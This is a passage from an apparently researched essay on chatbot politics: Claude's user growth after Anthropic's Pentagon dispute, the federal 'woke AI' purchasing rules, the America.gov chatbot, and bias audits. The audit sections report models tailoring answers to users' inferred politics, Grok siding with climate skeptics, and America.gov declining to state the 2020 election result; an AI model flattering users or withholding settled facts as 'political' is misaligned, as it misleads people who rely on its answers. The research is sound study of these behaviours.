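An increase of 1.4 points equals nearly four million adults, but only about 50 to 90 people in each wave said they used Claude. With numbers this small, careless respondents can distort the result, so Epoch AI removed anyone who claimed to have used "Clarity AI", a service that doesn't exist.

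Epoch AI tested whether the rise was more than luck by fitting a line through the three results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users, because they work better than percentages when the percentages are small. The one-sided p-value was 0.0448, meaning that if Claude's use had been flat, chance would produce a rise at least this steep about 4.5 percent of the time. That is just under the usual cutoff of 5 percent. A two-sided test, which allows for a fall as well as a rise, would give about 9 percent, which is above the cutoff.

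Claude was the only service in the survey with a significant upward trend. But if ten services all have flat use and their results are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a significant trend by luck. When Epoch AI corrected for ten tests, Claude's trend was no longer significant. Epoch AI still treats the Claude test as its main result because it specified that test in advance.

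A straight line also poorly fits a number that jumps and then levels off. The confidence intervals for the first two waves do not overlap, so the increase in early March is probably real, though the evidence for a continuing trend is weak.

A more serious problem is that the survey has no data from before the refusal. When the first wave began on 3 March, Claude had already led Apple's chart for three days, and the survey's question about the past week covered that weekend. If most of the switching happened at once, the first wave's 3.0 percent should already include much of it. The later rise to 4.4 percent would then reflect people who heard the news late, or something else. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* covers the days just before the refusal. It found that 6 percent of adults ever used Claude and 44 percent ever used ChatGPT, but these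 figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's because more people ever use a chatbot than use it in a given week.

### Whether the gain lasted

The survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos is of limited help after April. The July wave covered only employed adults (Ipsos, 2026). A wave on 9–11 October covered all adults again but asked about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that such wording changes may affect the answers, so the October results are not strictly comparable with those from March.

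Edison Research also surveyed about 1,000 American adults on 5–9 February, before the dispute, and again on 14–18 May, according to SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026). PPC Land reports that the share using Claude weekly rose from 4 percent to 9 percent between the two surveys. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the five-point rise. By May, Claude had therefore either kept its new users or replaced those it lost.

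The growth continued into the autumn. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* describes estimates by the marketing agency Graphite, based on web and app data from Similarweb. In September 2026, people around the world opened Claude about 20 times as often as a year earlier. OpenAI's Pentagon deal did not stop ChatGPT from growing either. ChatGPT's sessions rose by 24 percent over the same year, and because it is so much larger, it added more than twice as many sessions as Claude did.

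These worldwide figures are weak evidence of how Americans reacted to the dispute. The United States accounts for only 8.8 percent of the traffic, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian report on Graphite's data. A twentyfold rise is also far more than a protest over one American contract could plausibly explain.

### Other explanations for Claude's growth

Claude was growing fast before Amodei's refusal. On 28 January it ranked 124th in Apple's American store. By 22 February, judging from Lee's figures, it was somewhere in the twenties, so it had climbed about 100 places before the dispute came to a head. The last twenty or so places may still have required more new downloads than the first hundred, because the leading apps are much more popular. TV Tech's *Comscore’s New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* reports that Claude had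 nearly 20 times as many desktop conversations in March 2026 as in October 2025. Even if the dispute had doubled the March number, conversations would have grown almost tenfold without it.

Some of Claude's new users would probably have come even without the dispute, because people were using more AI of every kind. The share of Americans who use any chatbot each week rose from 52 to 65 percent between February and May, according to SSRS. PPC Land reports that Gemini rose from 25 to 38 percent over the same months, although Google had no part in the dispute. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August.

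Many of Claude's users may have come to it through work. PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* finds that encountering a chatbot at work makes people much more likely to take up Claude, but has little to do with ChatGPT's popularity. The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* reports that in surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos, 80 percent of Claude's users lived in households earning more than $100,000 a year, compared with 56 percent of Gemini's. When an employer buys Claude for its programmers, it adds users who may have no opinion about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

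None of this explains why downloads doubled in two days that weekend. A trend that had been running for months wouldn't cause such a sudden jump, and Gemini's downloads rose by only 9 percent over the same two days. A new model could cause one, but only if it came out that week. Lee mentions a recent feature that let people import the memories another chatbot had stored about them, which would have made switching easier for anyone who already wanted to leave ChatGPT.

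Free publicity is a more serious rival explanation because it began at the same time as the protest. Most Americans had never used Claude, and for several days the news was full of it. Curiosity could explain many of Claude's downloads, but not the ChatGPT uninstalls, since people can try Claude without deleting ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also in the news that weekend, yet its downloads fell. Claude most likely gained from both curiosity and approval, and at least some of the people who deleted ChatGPT were probably protesting. How much each contributed is unknown.

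To find out why Claude gained users, a researcher would need to follow the same people from February to May. Epoch AI drew a new sample for each wave, so its figures can't show whether a new Claude user had left ChatGPT or merely added a second chatbot. People who tried Claude out of curiosity would tend to keep ChatGPT and drop Claude within weeks, while people who objected to the deal should have canceled ChatGPT and be able to say why. If a better model caused the rise, it should have begun on the model's release date and been just as strong in countries where few people followed the Pentagon story. OpenAI and Anthropic could check much of this from the dates and countries of their sign-ups and cancellations, but neither appears to have published them.

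### Reputation with Democrats and Republicans

Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic almost equally in the May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known American companies, even though Anthropic had defied a Republican administration. Their scores differed by only 1 point, according to Axios, and Anthropic ranked 15th overall. OpenAI ranked 68th, and Republicans rated it 12 points higher than Democrats did. In 2024, the two parties' scores for OpenAI had differed by 1 point.

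The pollster John Gerzema said that every AI company in the group except Anthropic had shifted to the right. OpenAI's gap can't be attributed to the Pentagon deal alone, because the comparison covers two years in which Republicans in general warmed to AI and Trump returned to office. The poll also measures reputation, and people can admire a company without using its app.

Anthropic's refusal also appealed to some people for reasons that aren't particularly left-wing. Jennifer Huddleston, a colleague of Inserra's at the libertarian Cato Institute, told the Inquirer it was "applaudable" that a company had stood up to the government to maintain its ethics and business choices. People who distrust state surveillance can agree with her whatever their views on taxes or abortion.

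### A company's conduct and its chatbot's answers

The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not what Claude tells the public. Neither company announced any change to the answers its customers received. Someone who moved from ChatGPT to Claude on 28 February got a chatbot from a company whose conduct they preferred. Claude's answer to a question about abortion might have differed from ChatGPT's, but not because of the dispute.

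Conduct and answers are not always this separate. Whether a model will help analyze surveillance data depends partly on its training and filters as well as on the contract, and OpenAI offers its control over both as protection against misuse. But this concerns the version supplied to the military, which consumers never see. (Federal rules on "woke AI" do concern a model's answers.)

Buyers judge a company's conduct from the news and its chatbot's answers from using it, and they may approve of one but not the other. A Catholic might admire Amodei for refusing the Pentagon on surveillance but dislike what Claude says about marriage. If she downloaded the app, Sensor Tower would count her the same as someone who agreed with Claude about everything.

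## The US government as a buyer of AI values

A person who dislikes a chatbot's politics can stop paying for it. The US government, which buys AI models for its departments, armed forces and agencies, can also write its objections into a contract, demand documents from the seller and charge the seller if the model doesn't comply. Its dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with Claude. Separate rules from July 2025 concern the answers a model gives. They cover only the models the government buys, but these are often the same models the public uses.

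### The executive order

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs the heads of federal agencies to buy large language models, the kind of model behind a chatbot, only if developers have built them according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order binds civilian and military departments, independent agencies and government-owned corporations. It places no duties on companies that don't sell to them, and according to its text the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

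The first principle is truth-seeking, which is also how xAI prefers to describe Grok. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second is ideological neutrality. A model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

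One of the order's examples is a model, evidently Google's Gemini in early 2024, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and Founding Fathers in pictures. The pictures were historically wrong, which violates the first principle. The model also seems to have followed instructions that Google had not shown to users, which would violate the second. If a user had asked for a Black Founding Father, the same picture would not have violated neutrality.

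The second principle leaves developers considerable discretion. A bias that a model picks up from its training data isn't intentional, so it doesn't clearly break the rule against intentionally building in judgments. The order also lets sellers meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results, and xAI already publishes Grok's prompts. Even a chatbot sold as conservative might satisfy the second principle by disclosing its slant. A chatbot with Arya's reported instruction to treat the 2020 election as rigged would still fail the order's truthfulness requirement.

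The order is less even-handed about which ideologies count, because it names only DEI. Its definition of DEI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race and sex, but it also includes using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and debate. A model that used those concepts to explain a study of hiring could be accurate and still count as ideological.

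Under the order, new contracts must require the model to comply with both principles. A seller that breaks this term gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the seller must pay the cost of removing the model from the agency's systems. Agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts where they can. The order gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

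### The budget office's guidance

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to explain how agencies should apply it. The office's director issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI", so the neutrality rule is worded the same for left and right.

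The guidance relies on paperwork. An agency buying a model must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency may also ask for the system prompt, details of content filters, results of the seller's tests for political bias, and a list of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance suggests that chatbots meant for the public may need this fuller set.

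The budget office sets no score that a model must reach and requires no independent test. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized it for letting sellers evaluate themselves. The criticism is fair, although agencies must also collect reports of biased answers from their own staff. A tougher rule would have had a drawback too, because an official would have had to decide which answers to questions about abortion or race were neutral.

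Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures to follow the guidance. They should state in each contract that these requirements are material to payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a fault. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

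Hickok also objected to the weak scrutiny of existing contracts, a problem that Grok illustrates. In September 2025, two months after the order and three months before the guidance, the General Services Administration (GSA) offered "Grok for Government" to every federal agency for 42 cents each, according to The New Republic. The GSA had canceled an earlier Grok contract after the chatbot praised Hitler. For deals that predate the guidance, agencies must add the new terms only where practicable, and must do so before using an option to extend the deal. The guidance doesn't require agencies to publish their decisions, so outsiders may not learn which models an agency questioned or turned down.

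### How a federal contract could change everyone's chatbot

A developer that wants federal business can build a separate version for the government, without changing the answers consumers get, or it can change the model that all its customers use. On the day Trump signed the order, one commentator told Michigan Public (2025) that companies might release "anti-woke" versions with fewer safeguards to win contracts.

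Whether a developer makes a second version for the government depends on what it costs. A different system prompt costs almost nothing, but may not be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told a columnist in The Spokesman-Review that controlling the "many subtle answers" a model gives under pressure is a leading-edge technical problem. A separate round of post-training changes the model's behavior more, but it is more expensive, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model.

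Suppose federal contracts bring a developer $100 million a year. A separate government model would cost $40 million a year, while changing the shared model would drive away consumers worth $10 million. The developer keeps $60 million if it builds two models and $90 million if it changes the shared one, so everybody gets the government's version. If the change would drive away consumers worth $50 million, the developer would build two. This hypothetical example shows how one customer can decide what millions of others get, including those who preferred the old answers but not strongly enough to leave.

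A price of 42 cents suggests that a developer may not be selling mainly for the revenue. It may hope for larger contracts later, or for the goodwill of a government that blacklisted Anthropic. The pressure these hopes put on a developer would not appear in any contract.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the government from official sources. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. TheWrap's *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* reports that the US chief design officer, Joe Gebbia, helped oversee the project and that Trump ordered federal agencies to connect their public services to the site.

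When asked who won the 2020 presidential election, the America.gov chatbot named Joe Biden and cited the National Archives, which records 306 electoral votes for him and 232 for Trump. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) describes Associated Press tests in which the chatbot also contradicted Trump on other subjects. It attributed recent warming largely to human emissions. It said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and that Trump had already been elected twice. It also used the name Department of Defense, which Trump has tried to replace.

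Truth Search AI had given answers that contradicted Trump in much the same way, but it cited conservative media, while America.gov's chatbot used his own government's records, many of them older than his presidency. An administration that wanted different answers could rewrite the web pages, and the chatbot would then repeat the new version.

While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot started telling the Associated Press that it couldn't answer "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached him and whether a jury had convicted him of felonies. At about 9:15 the next morning, it told an Axios reporter that it did not provide political commentary, "including election results". But *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot still named Biden as the winner when a colleague of Lotz's asked in Arkansas, and that in Florida its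 reply changed with the wording of the question. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot also kept rejecting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

Nobody has established that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, although Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story says it did. The White House told Axios only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the GSA did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's restrictions.

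A deliberate edit is plausible. Democrats such as Senator Adam Schiff were already circulating the first answers when the refusals appeared, and the refusals covered several embarrassing subjects at once in similar words. The refusals could also have innocent causes. David Nesting, a former technology official at the government's personnel office, told Lotz that a model may by chance answer a borderline political question one time and refuse it the next. Gemini and Grok may also respond differently to the same question, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

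Nesting's explanations account well for the different replies that people in different places got on Wednesday morning. They account less well for the change during the launch, though there were few tests. Someone may have tightened an instruction on Tuesday and relaxed it on Wednesday, perhaps just to keep the site to practical questions. Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation likewise thought chance could be responsible, but said the restrictions might also be skewing answers toward what the president or his party wants.

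Dated copies of the system prompt would probably settle the question. The budget office's guidance lets an agency ask Google and xAI for their system prompts but doesn't require it to publish its own, and America.gov told Axios that it could not share its instructions. The order's test for an ideological judgment is whether the user can readily find out about it, and the government's own chatbot did badly on that test.

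It's harder to decide whether the refusals broke the truth-seeking principle. A refusal isn't a false statement, and the order doesn't specify when a model may decline to answer. But the result of the 2020 election is on the official record, and a chatbot that classes it as political commentary treats a fact as an opinion.

People who dislike America.gov can still ask another chatbot who won the 2020 election. From early 2027, however, the site is due to handle forms and applications for services that only the government provides, including enrollment in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

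### Vance's call for a law

Vice President JD Vance went further than the order in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. He said the creators of almost every powerful model, with the "possible exception" of Elon Musk, are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He predicted that they would put their worldview into every search and every chat unless they were accountable to the American people. His office posted the passage on AI, which The New Republic reproduces.

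The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* quotes Vance urging Congress to pass protections for free speech. Without them, he expected the next Democratic president to preside over the worst censorship in the country's history. In the published passages, he doesn't name a bill or say whose speech it would protect. A law could stop the government from pressing developers to suppress opinions. It could also stop developers from building in their own opinions, a freedom Inserra wants to defend.

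Critics replied that Vance had picked the wrong exception. An opinion writer in The New Republic pointed out that Musk is the one developer caught changing a chatbot's answers to match his own beliefs, which the record of Grok's edits supports, and that OpenAI's president had given $12.5 million to a group supporting Trump. The writer went too far in claiming "zero evidence" of developers secretly building in liberal politics. Brookings says chatbots lean liberal, "sometimes deliberately so", and Gemini's pictures are the obvious example. Still, an instruction about diversity in pictures is much narrower than a worldview built into every answer, and scholars told Michigan Public in 2025 that they had no proof that any major chatbot was built to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones.

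The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceiving consumers, had already turned to consumer products. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on companies that "distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". Such companies could be breaking that law even if they sell nothing to the government. Disclosure matters a good deal here, as it does under the order. Gab, which advertises Arya's slant, might face less legal risk than a company that promises neutrality and doesn't deliver it.

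### Correcting the market or overruling it

The case for federal pressure starts with consumers' inability to see what shapes a chatbot's answers. Macias (2026), in *The AI you use every day is biased*, writes that hidden design choices shape a chatbot's responses and that many users don't realize it. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, told Fox News that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media, and praised Grok for letting users see its sources. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, presents it as protecting Americans from biased answers. If buyers cannot see how products differ, they cannot correct a slant by switching. The government can demand documents that no subscriber could obtain, but under the guidance, those documents go to the agency. Ordinary users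 gain only if the developer publishes them or changes the model everyone uses.

Opponents argue that the government would be choosing for people who can choose for themselves. A Cato Institute commentary written before the Samford speech agrees with Inserra about consumer choice and adds that people can uncover bias by comparing several models' answers. It predicts that a legal duty of objectivity would slow new releases, since any model that officials had not vetted would be a liability. Its example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write offensive posts. Microsoft took it offline within 48 hours and learned from the failure.

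Participants in a Hoover Institution workshop doubted that a decree of political neutrality could work, because someone would have to define neutrality and oversee the models' answers. Several expected a marketplace of models with different political values instead.

These objections are stronger against a general law, or a broad version of the trade commission's policy, than against the order. A customer may specify what it buys, and a customs officer doesn't need a chatbot with views on abortion. The order is harder to defend where it names only one side's ideas. A Democratic president could keep the same contract terms and remedies but put conservative ideas on the list.

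### Whether any consumer chatbot has changed

Brookings ran the most direct test. In late 2025, its researchers compared their quiz results with Rozado's earlier ones to see whether chatbots had shifted with the politics of Washington. They found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative. The order can't explain Grok's best-known edits, because xAI made them in the weeks before Trump signed it. The researchers ran their tests before the guidance came out, so the results don't cover what developers did once agencies began writing the new terms into contracts.

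One change in the Brookings results does fit the order's idea of neutrality. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after the order, refused political quiz questions far more often than the model before it. The researchers thought Anthropic might have added safeguards but did not connect this with federal contracts, and a company can have many reasons to keep its chatbot out of politics. Meta had already advertised a model with less political lean in April 2025, three months before the order.

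The New Republic's opinion writer sees federal pressure behind a different change, in the news sources that chatbots use. Meta agreed in July 2026 to use material from Newsmax, a right-wing outlet that has paid to settle defamation suits by two makers of voting machines. Apple included Newsmax among the sources for its Siri assistant in the week of Vance's speech. Nine months earlier, the head of the Federal Trade Commission had warned Apple that favoring left-wing sources in its news app might be illegal. The timing suggests that the warning influenced Apple, but Apple has not said why it chose Newsmax, and its list also includes the BBC, CNN and *The Guardian*. Even if the warning did influence Apple, it came from a regulator and was unrelated to government purchasing. Adding Newsmax may also have little effect on Siri's answers, since conservative sources had little effect on Truth Search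 AI's.

None of these cases shows a developer changing its consumer chatbot because of the order or the guidance. A better test would be to ask each model the same questions before and after its developer accepted the new contract terms, and compare the results with those for models from developers that sell nothing to the government. If only the federal suppliers' models gave different answers, and the shift happened when their contracts changed, the order would be the most likely cause.

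## Audits of whether the rival chatbots give different answers

Customers can choose among values only if the chatbots on sale differ. Researchers check this with audits, in which they ask several chatbots the same questions and score the answers. The results seem contradictory. One audit rated Grok a moderate liberal, while another found it firmly anti-abortion. Arya scored at the far right on a quiz but gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones in a newspaper's test. Much of the disagreement comes from how the auditors ask their questions and what information the chatbot has about the person asking.

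Suppose an auditor wants to know where a chatbot stands on the death penalty. A questionnaire offers a statement and a fixed set of replies, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so a chatbot that would normally set out both sides has to pick one. An open question lets the chatbot reply in its own words, and the auditor then has to decide which side the reply favors. In a conversation, the auditor plays a user who talks about the subject for a while before asking, which gives the chatbot time to learn what the user thinks. (Some researchers ask members of the public to rate the slant of answers, and the next section covers what they found.)

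In a Swiss study, models' apparent politics depended on how they were tested. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models Smartvote, a political questionnaire, and they agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. But when models voted on real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with two parties of the center and center-right. The paper's explanation is that models may endorse progressive principles in the abstract but not the policies that follow from them, once concrete costs and counterarguments appear. Two models voted No regardless of the proposal's political direction, which can look like moderation when votes are averaged.

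### Quizzes and open questions

In 2025, Brookings reported quiz scores for seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok and two openly political ones, Arya and Truth Search. The researchers used the 62 statements of the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked each question in a new chat, reminded the chatbot up to five times if it didn't pick an option, and entered the most frequent of its three answers into the quiz.

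Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both the economic and the social scale of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz put it in the group furthest to the right. Arya also garbled some of the answer options, writing "agreeStrongly", for example. Truth Search came out as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz. Grok's move to the right showed on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The quiz has only 16 questions, so a few answers can move a chatbot from one group to another. Neither label is therefore much help in predicting what Grok will tell a user who asks about rent control.

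Schaul's test for The Washington Post, from June 2026, used open questions. The newspaper sorted the answers of six models by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder reports how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
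| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more exclusively right-leaning answers than any other model, including Arya, but it gave more exclusively left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Small gaps in this table mean little. The percentages are all consistent with a 30-question test, and on a test of that size Grok and Claude would differ by only one answer.

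Hindi (2026) writes in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that the newspaper wanted to find out whether chatbots give balanced answers on controversial political topics. Gemini did best by that standard, presenting both sides 93 percent of the time. It was also the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, namely that doing so could strengthen the economy. Some buyers will not want that much balance. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus, so an accurate chatbot would look left-wing. That objection is reasonable for climate change, but it doesn't apply to the death penalty, which no scientific finding settles. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades.

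Arya's two results are hard to reconcile. Gab may have trained it on material that resembles quiz questions, as Rozado did with RightWingGPT, and this training may carry over poorly to free discussion. Gab advertises Arya's place on the Political Compass, so it has a reason to train for quizzes. Or Gab may have changed the model in the months between the tests. Asking Arya about the same issues on the same day, once as quiz items and once as open questions, would show which explanation is right. Until someone runs that test, a conservative who buys Arya because of its quiz score can't be sure of getting conservative answers.

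### The user a chatbot imagines

Like many auditors, Brookings and the newspaper did not tell the chatbots the user's politics. Danish researchers who tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others in early 2026 also gave them no background information, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). But a model may still infer who is asking, and that can affect its answers. Accommodation is the political form of what computer scientists call sycophancy, which *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines as a tendency to align with a user's stated or implied views instead of giving a neutral or objective view.

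*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) measured how much models adjust their answers to the user by adding one sentence to the usual questionnaires. The study gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and checked which party's voters each answer resembled. With no information about the user, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 percent.

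The sentence from the Republican moved the answers much further, perhaps because the models already assumed the unnamed user was a liberal. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked what answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option 75 percent of the time. Asked to describe the person, they nearly always suggested a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, and the difference could also arise because the answers had less room to move left. But telling the models that the user was an academic auditor hardly changed their answers, as we would expect if they had already assumed it.

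On this account, a left-leaning quiz score partly reflects how the model answers when it infers that the user is a left-leaning academic. Anyone who asks a question without giving personal details still gets left-leaning answers, but a Republican may not get them after a week of talking to the same chatbot.

### Timoneda's 7,500 conversations

Most people don't announce their party when they talk to a chatbot. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested accommodation in conversations closer to ordinary use. A scripted user greets the chatbot, explains why the subject is on their mind, gives their opinion over several messages and says thank you. The user then asks a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. Only the user's opinions vary between conversations on the same subject. On abortion, they range in five steps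 from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and in a further set of conversations the user asks without having revealed anything.

Timoneda ran every combination of model, subject and user 50 times, for a total of 7,500 conversations. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The subjects were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda registered the design before collecting the data, which guards against choosing the analysis to suit the results.

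GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored all the answers from 0 to 10, including their own. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. Auditors typically give a refusal the middle score, but Timoneda counted refusals separately, and treated an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either. Counting refusals separately matters because very different chatbots can have the same average. If refusals were scored 5, a chatbot that refuses everybody, one that gives everybody a compromise, and one that gives liberals answers scored 10 and conservatives answers scored 0 would all average 5.

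The table shows the results on abortion. The scores cover only answers that took a position, and the last column gives the number of such answers to users who had revealed their views.

| Model | Refused | Score with strong liberals | Score with strong conservatives | Answers taking a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 8.40 | 4.82 | 649 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 8.21 | 0.09 | 178 |
| Mistral | 78% | 8.35 | 6.65 | 135 |
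| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 4.05 | 0.07 | 122 |
| Claude | 92% | – | – | 65 |
| Gemma | 100% | none | none | 0 |

GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Grok did roughly the reverse, giving strong conservatives their own view when it answered them and strong liberals a position slightly on the restrictive side of the middle. DeepSeek gave each group almost exactly the view that group already held.

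Claude varied mainly in which users it gave an opinion to. It took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3 percent of its answers to everybody else. The positions were moderate on average, some liberal and some conservative, so strong conservatives got an opinion more often but couldn't count on it matching their own.

A chatbot can also take sides before the user asks a question. When Timoneda scored replies to users' opening statements, DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward the user's position, though both later refused about three-quarters of the direct questions. Grok argued against strong liberals. Claude stayed in the middle until a strong conservative called for a total abortion ban, and its replies then averaged 2.97. Timoneda calls this accommodation, but in every one of those replies Claude argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy.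 Under the scoring rules, any reply that ends up near a ban gets a low number, even if the chatbot tells the user that a total ban goes too far.

### Other subjects

The models' behavior varied by subject. On Catalan independence, Claude refused nearly everyone, regardless of their views. DeepSeek, which had refused most questions about abortion, answered about two-thirds of these, and its answers moved across almost the whole scale to match the user's view, from 1.74 with the strongest supporters of Spanish unity to 9.81 with the strongest supporters of independence. Grok sided with Spain whatever the user thought. A buyer who learns how a chatbot handles abortion therefore can't assume that it handles other disputes the same way.

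On climate change, a score of 10 means that an answer agrees with the scientific consensus that humans are causing a serious problem. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral scored above 9.8 even with users who called climate change a hoax. Gemma refused to answer skeptics almost half the time. Grok scored 9.64 when it was told nothing about the user but 6.78 with strong skeptics. In 22 or 31 percent of its answers, depending on how skeptical the user was, Grok fully sided with the skeptic, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. A smaller test on vaccine safety, scored only by GPT-5.5, found the same weakness in Grok. xAI sells Grok as truth-seeking, so this result is more awkward for the company than Grok's views on abortion, which is not a question that facts can settle.

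All six models called Nazism evil, with average scores of at least 9.6 out of 10, even though the scripted user said that history judges the Nazis too harshly. When pressed for a straight answer, models often replied only "Yes", which the scorers couldn't interpret because they saw each answer without the question. Timoneda rescored those answers in context.

All six models moved toward the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. Even Claude, which was reserved about abortion, went from a score of 4.5 with a user who hated pineapple to 8.2 with one who loved it. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy, because the models are evidently able to accommodate people. The pizza result does show this ability, but not that anyone at Anthropic decided Claude should answer strong conservatives more than it answers other people, since training can produce a pattern that nobody planned.

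At the end of the abortion conversations, the user also asked whether people should have free access to guns. Grok gave a bare "Yes" in 16 of its 46 answers to strongly anti-abortion users, and in none of its answers to supporters of abortion rights. It seems to have inferred users' broader politics from their views on abortion. The other models' answers about guns did not vary with the user's views on abortion in this way. This finding is fragile, however. It disappears when the only scorer is Claude, which gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same middle score.

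### From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3

Timoneda had saved 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from February 2026, and compared them with the July conversations with Grok 4.3. These are the average scores when Grok took a position, with the number of answers in brackets:

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.24 (34) | 4.41 (44) |
| Moderately liberal | 5.05 (44) | 5.05 (22) |
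| Undecided | none (0) | 3.30 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 1.90 (20) | 3.58 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 0.00 (2) | 0.83 (24) |

Grok 3 agreed with strong liberals when it answered them at all, but Grok 4.3 did not. The newer model also answered conservatives far more often. Timoneda describes it as significantly more conservative, which is true of its answers to strong liberals, but moderate conservatives got a less restrictive answer than before. Scoring refusals as 5 would have hidden nearly all of these changes, since Grok's average on that basis fell only from 5.10 to 4.72.

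GPT-5.5 alone scored both sets, and Timoneda had not registered the comparison in advance. The comparison also does not show why Grok changed. xAI may have wanted a more conservative model, or the shift may be a side effect of training it for something else. Nobody can rerun the older half of the test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

### How far to trust the figures

Timoneda reached GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok through their developers' APIs and ran the other three models on local machines. The Grok app combines the model with xAI's system prompt and any filters xAI has added, some of which the API may leave out. The results are therefore better evidence about models than about the products people pay for, especially in the case of Google, whose consumer chatbot is Gemini, not Gemma. Brookings used the chatbots themselves, as a customer would.

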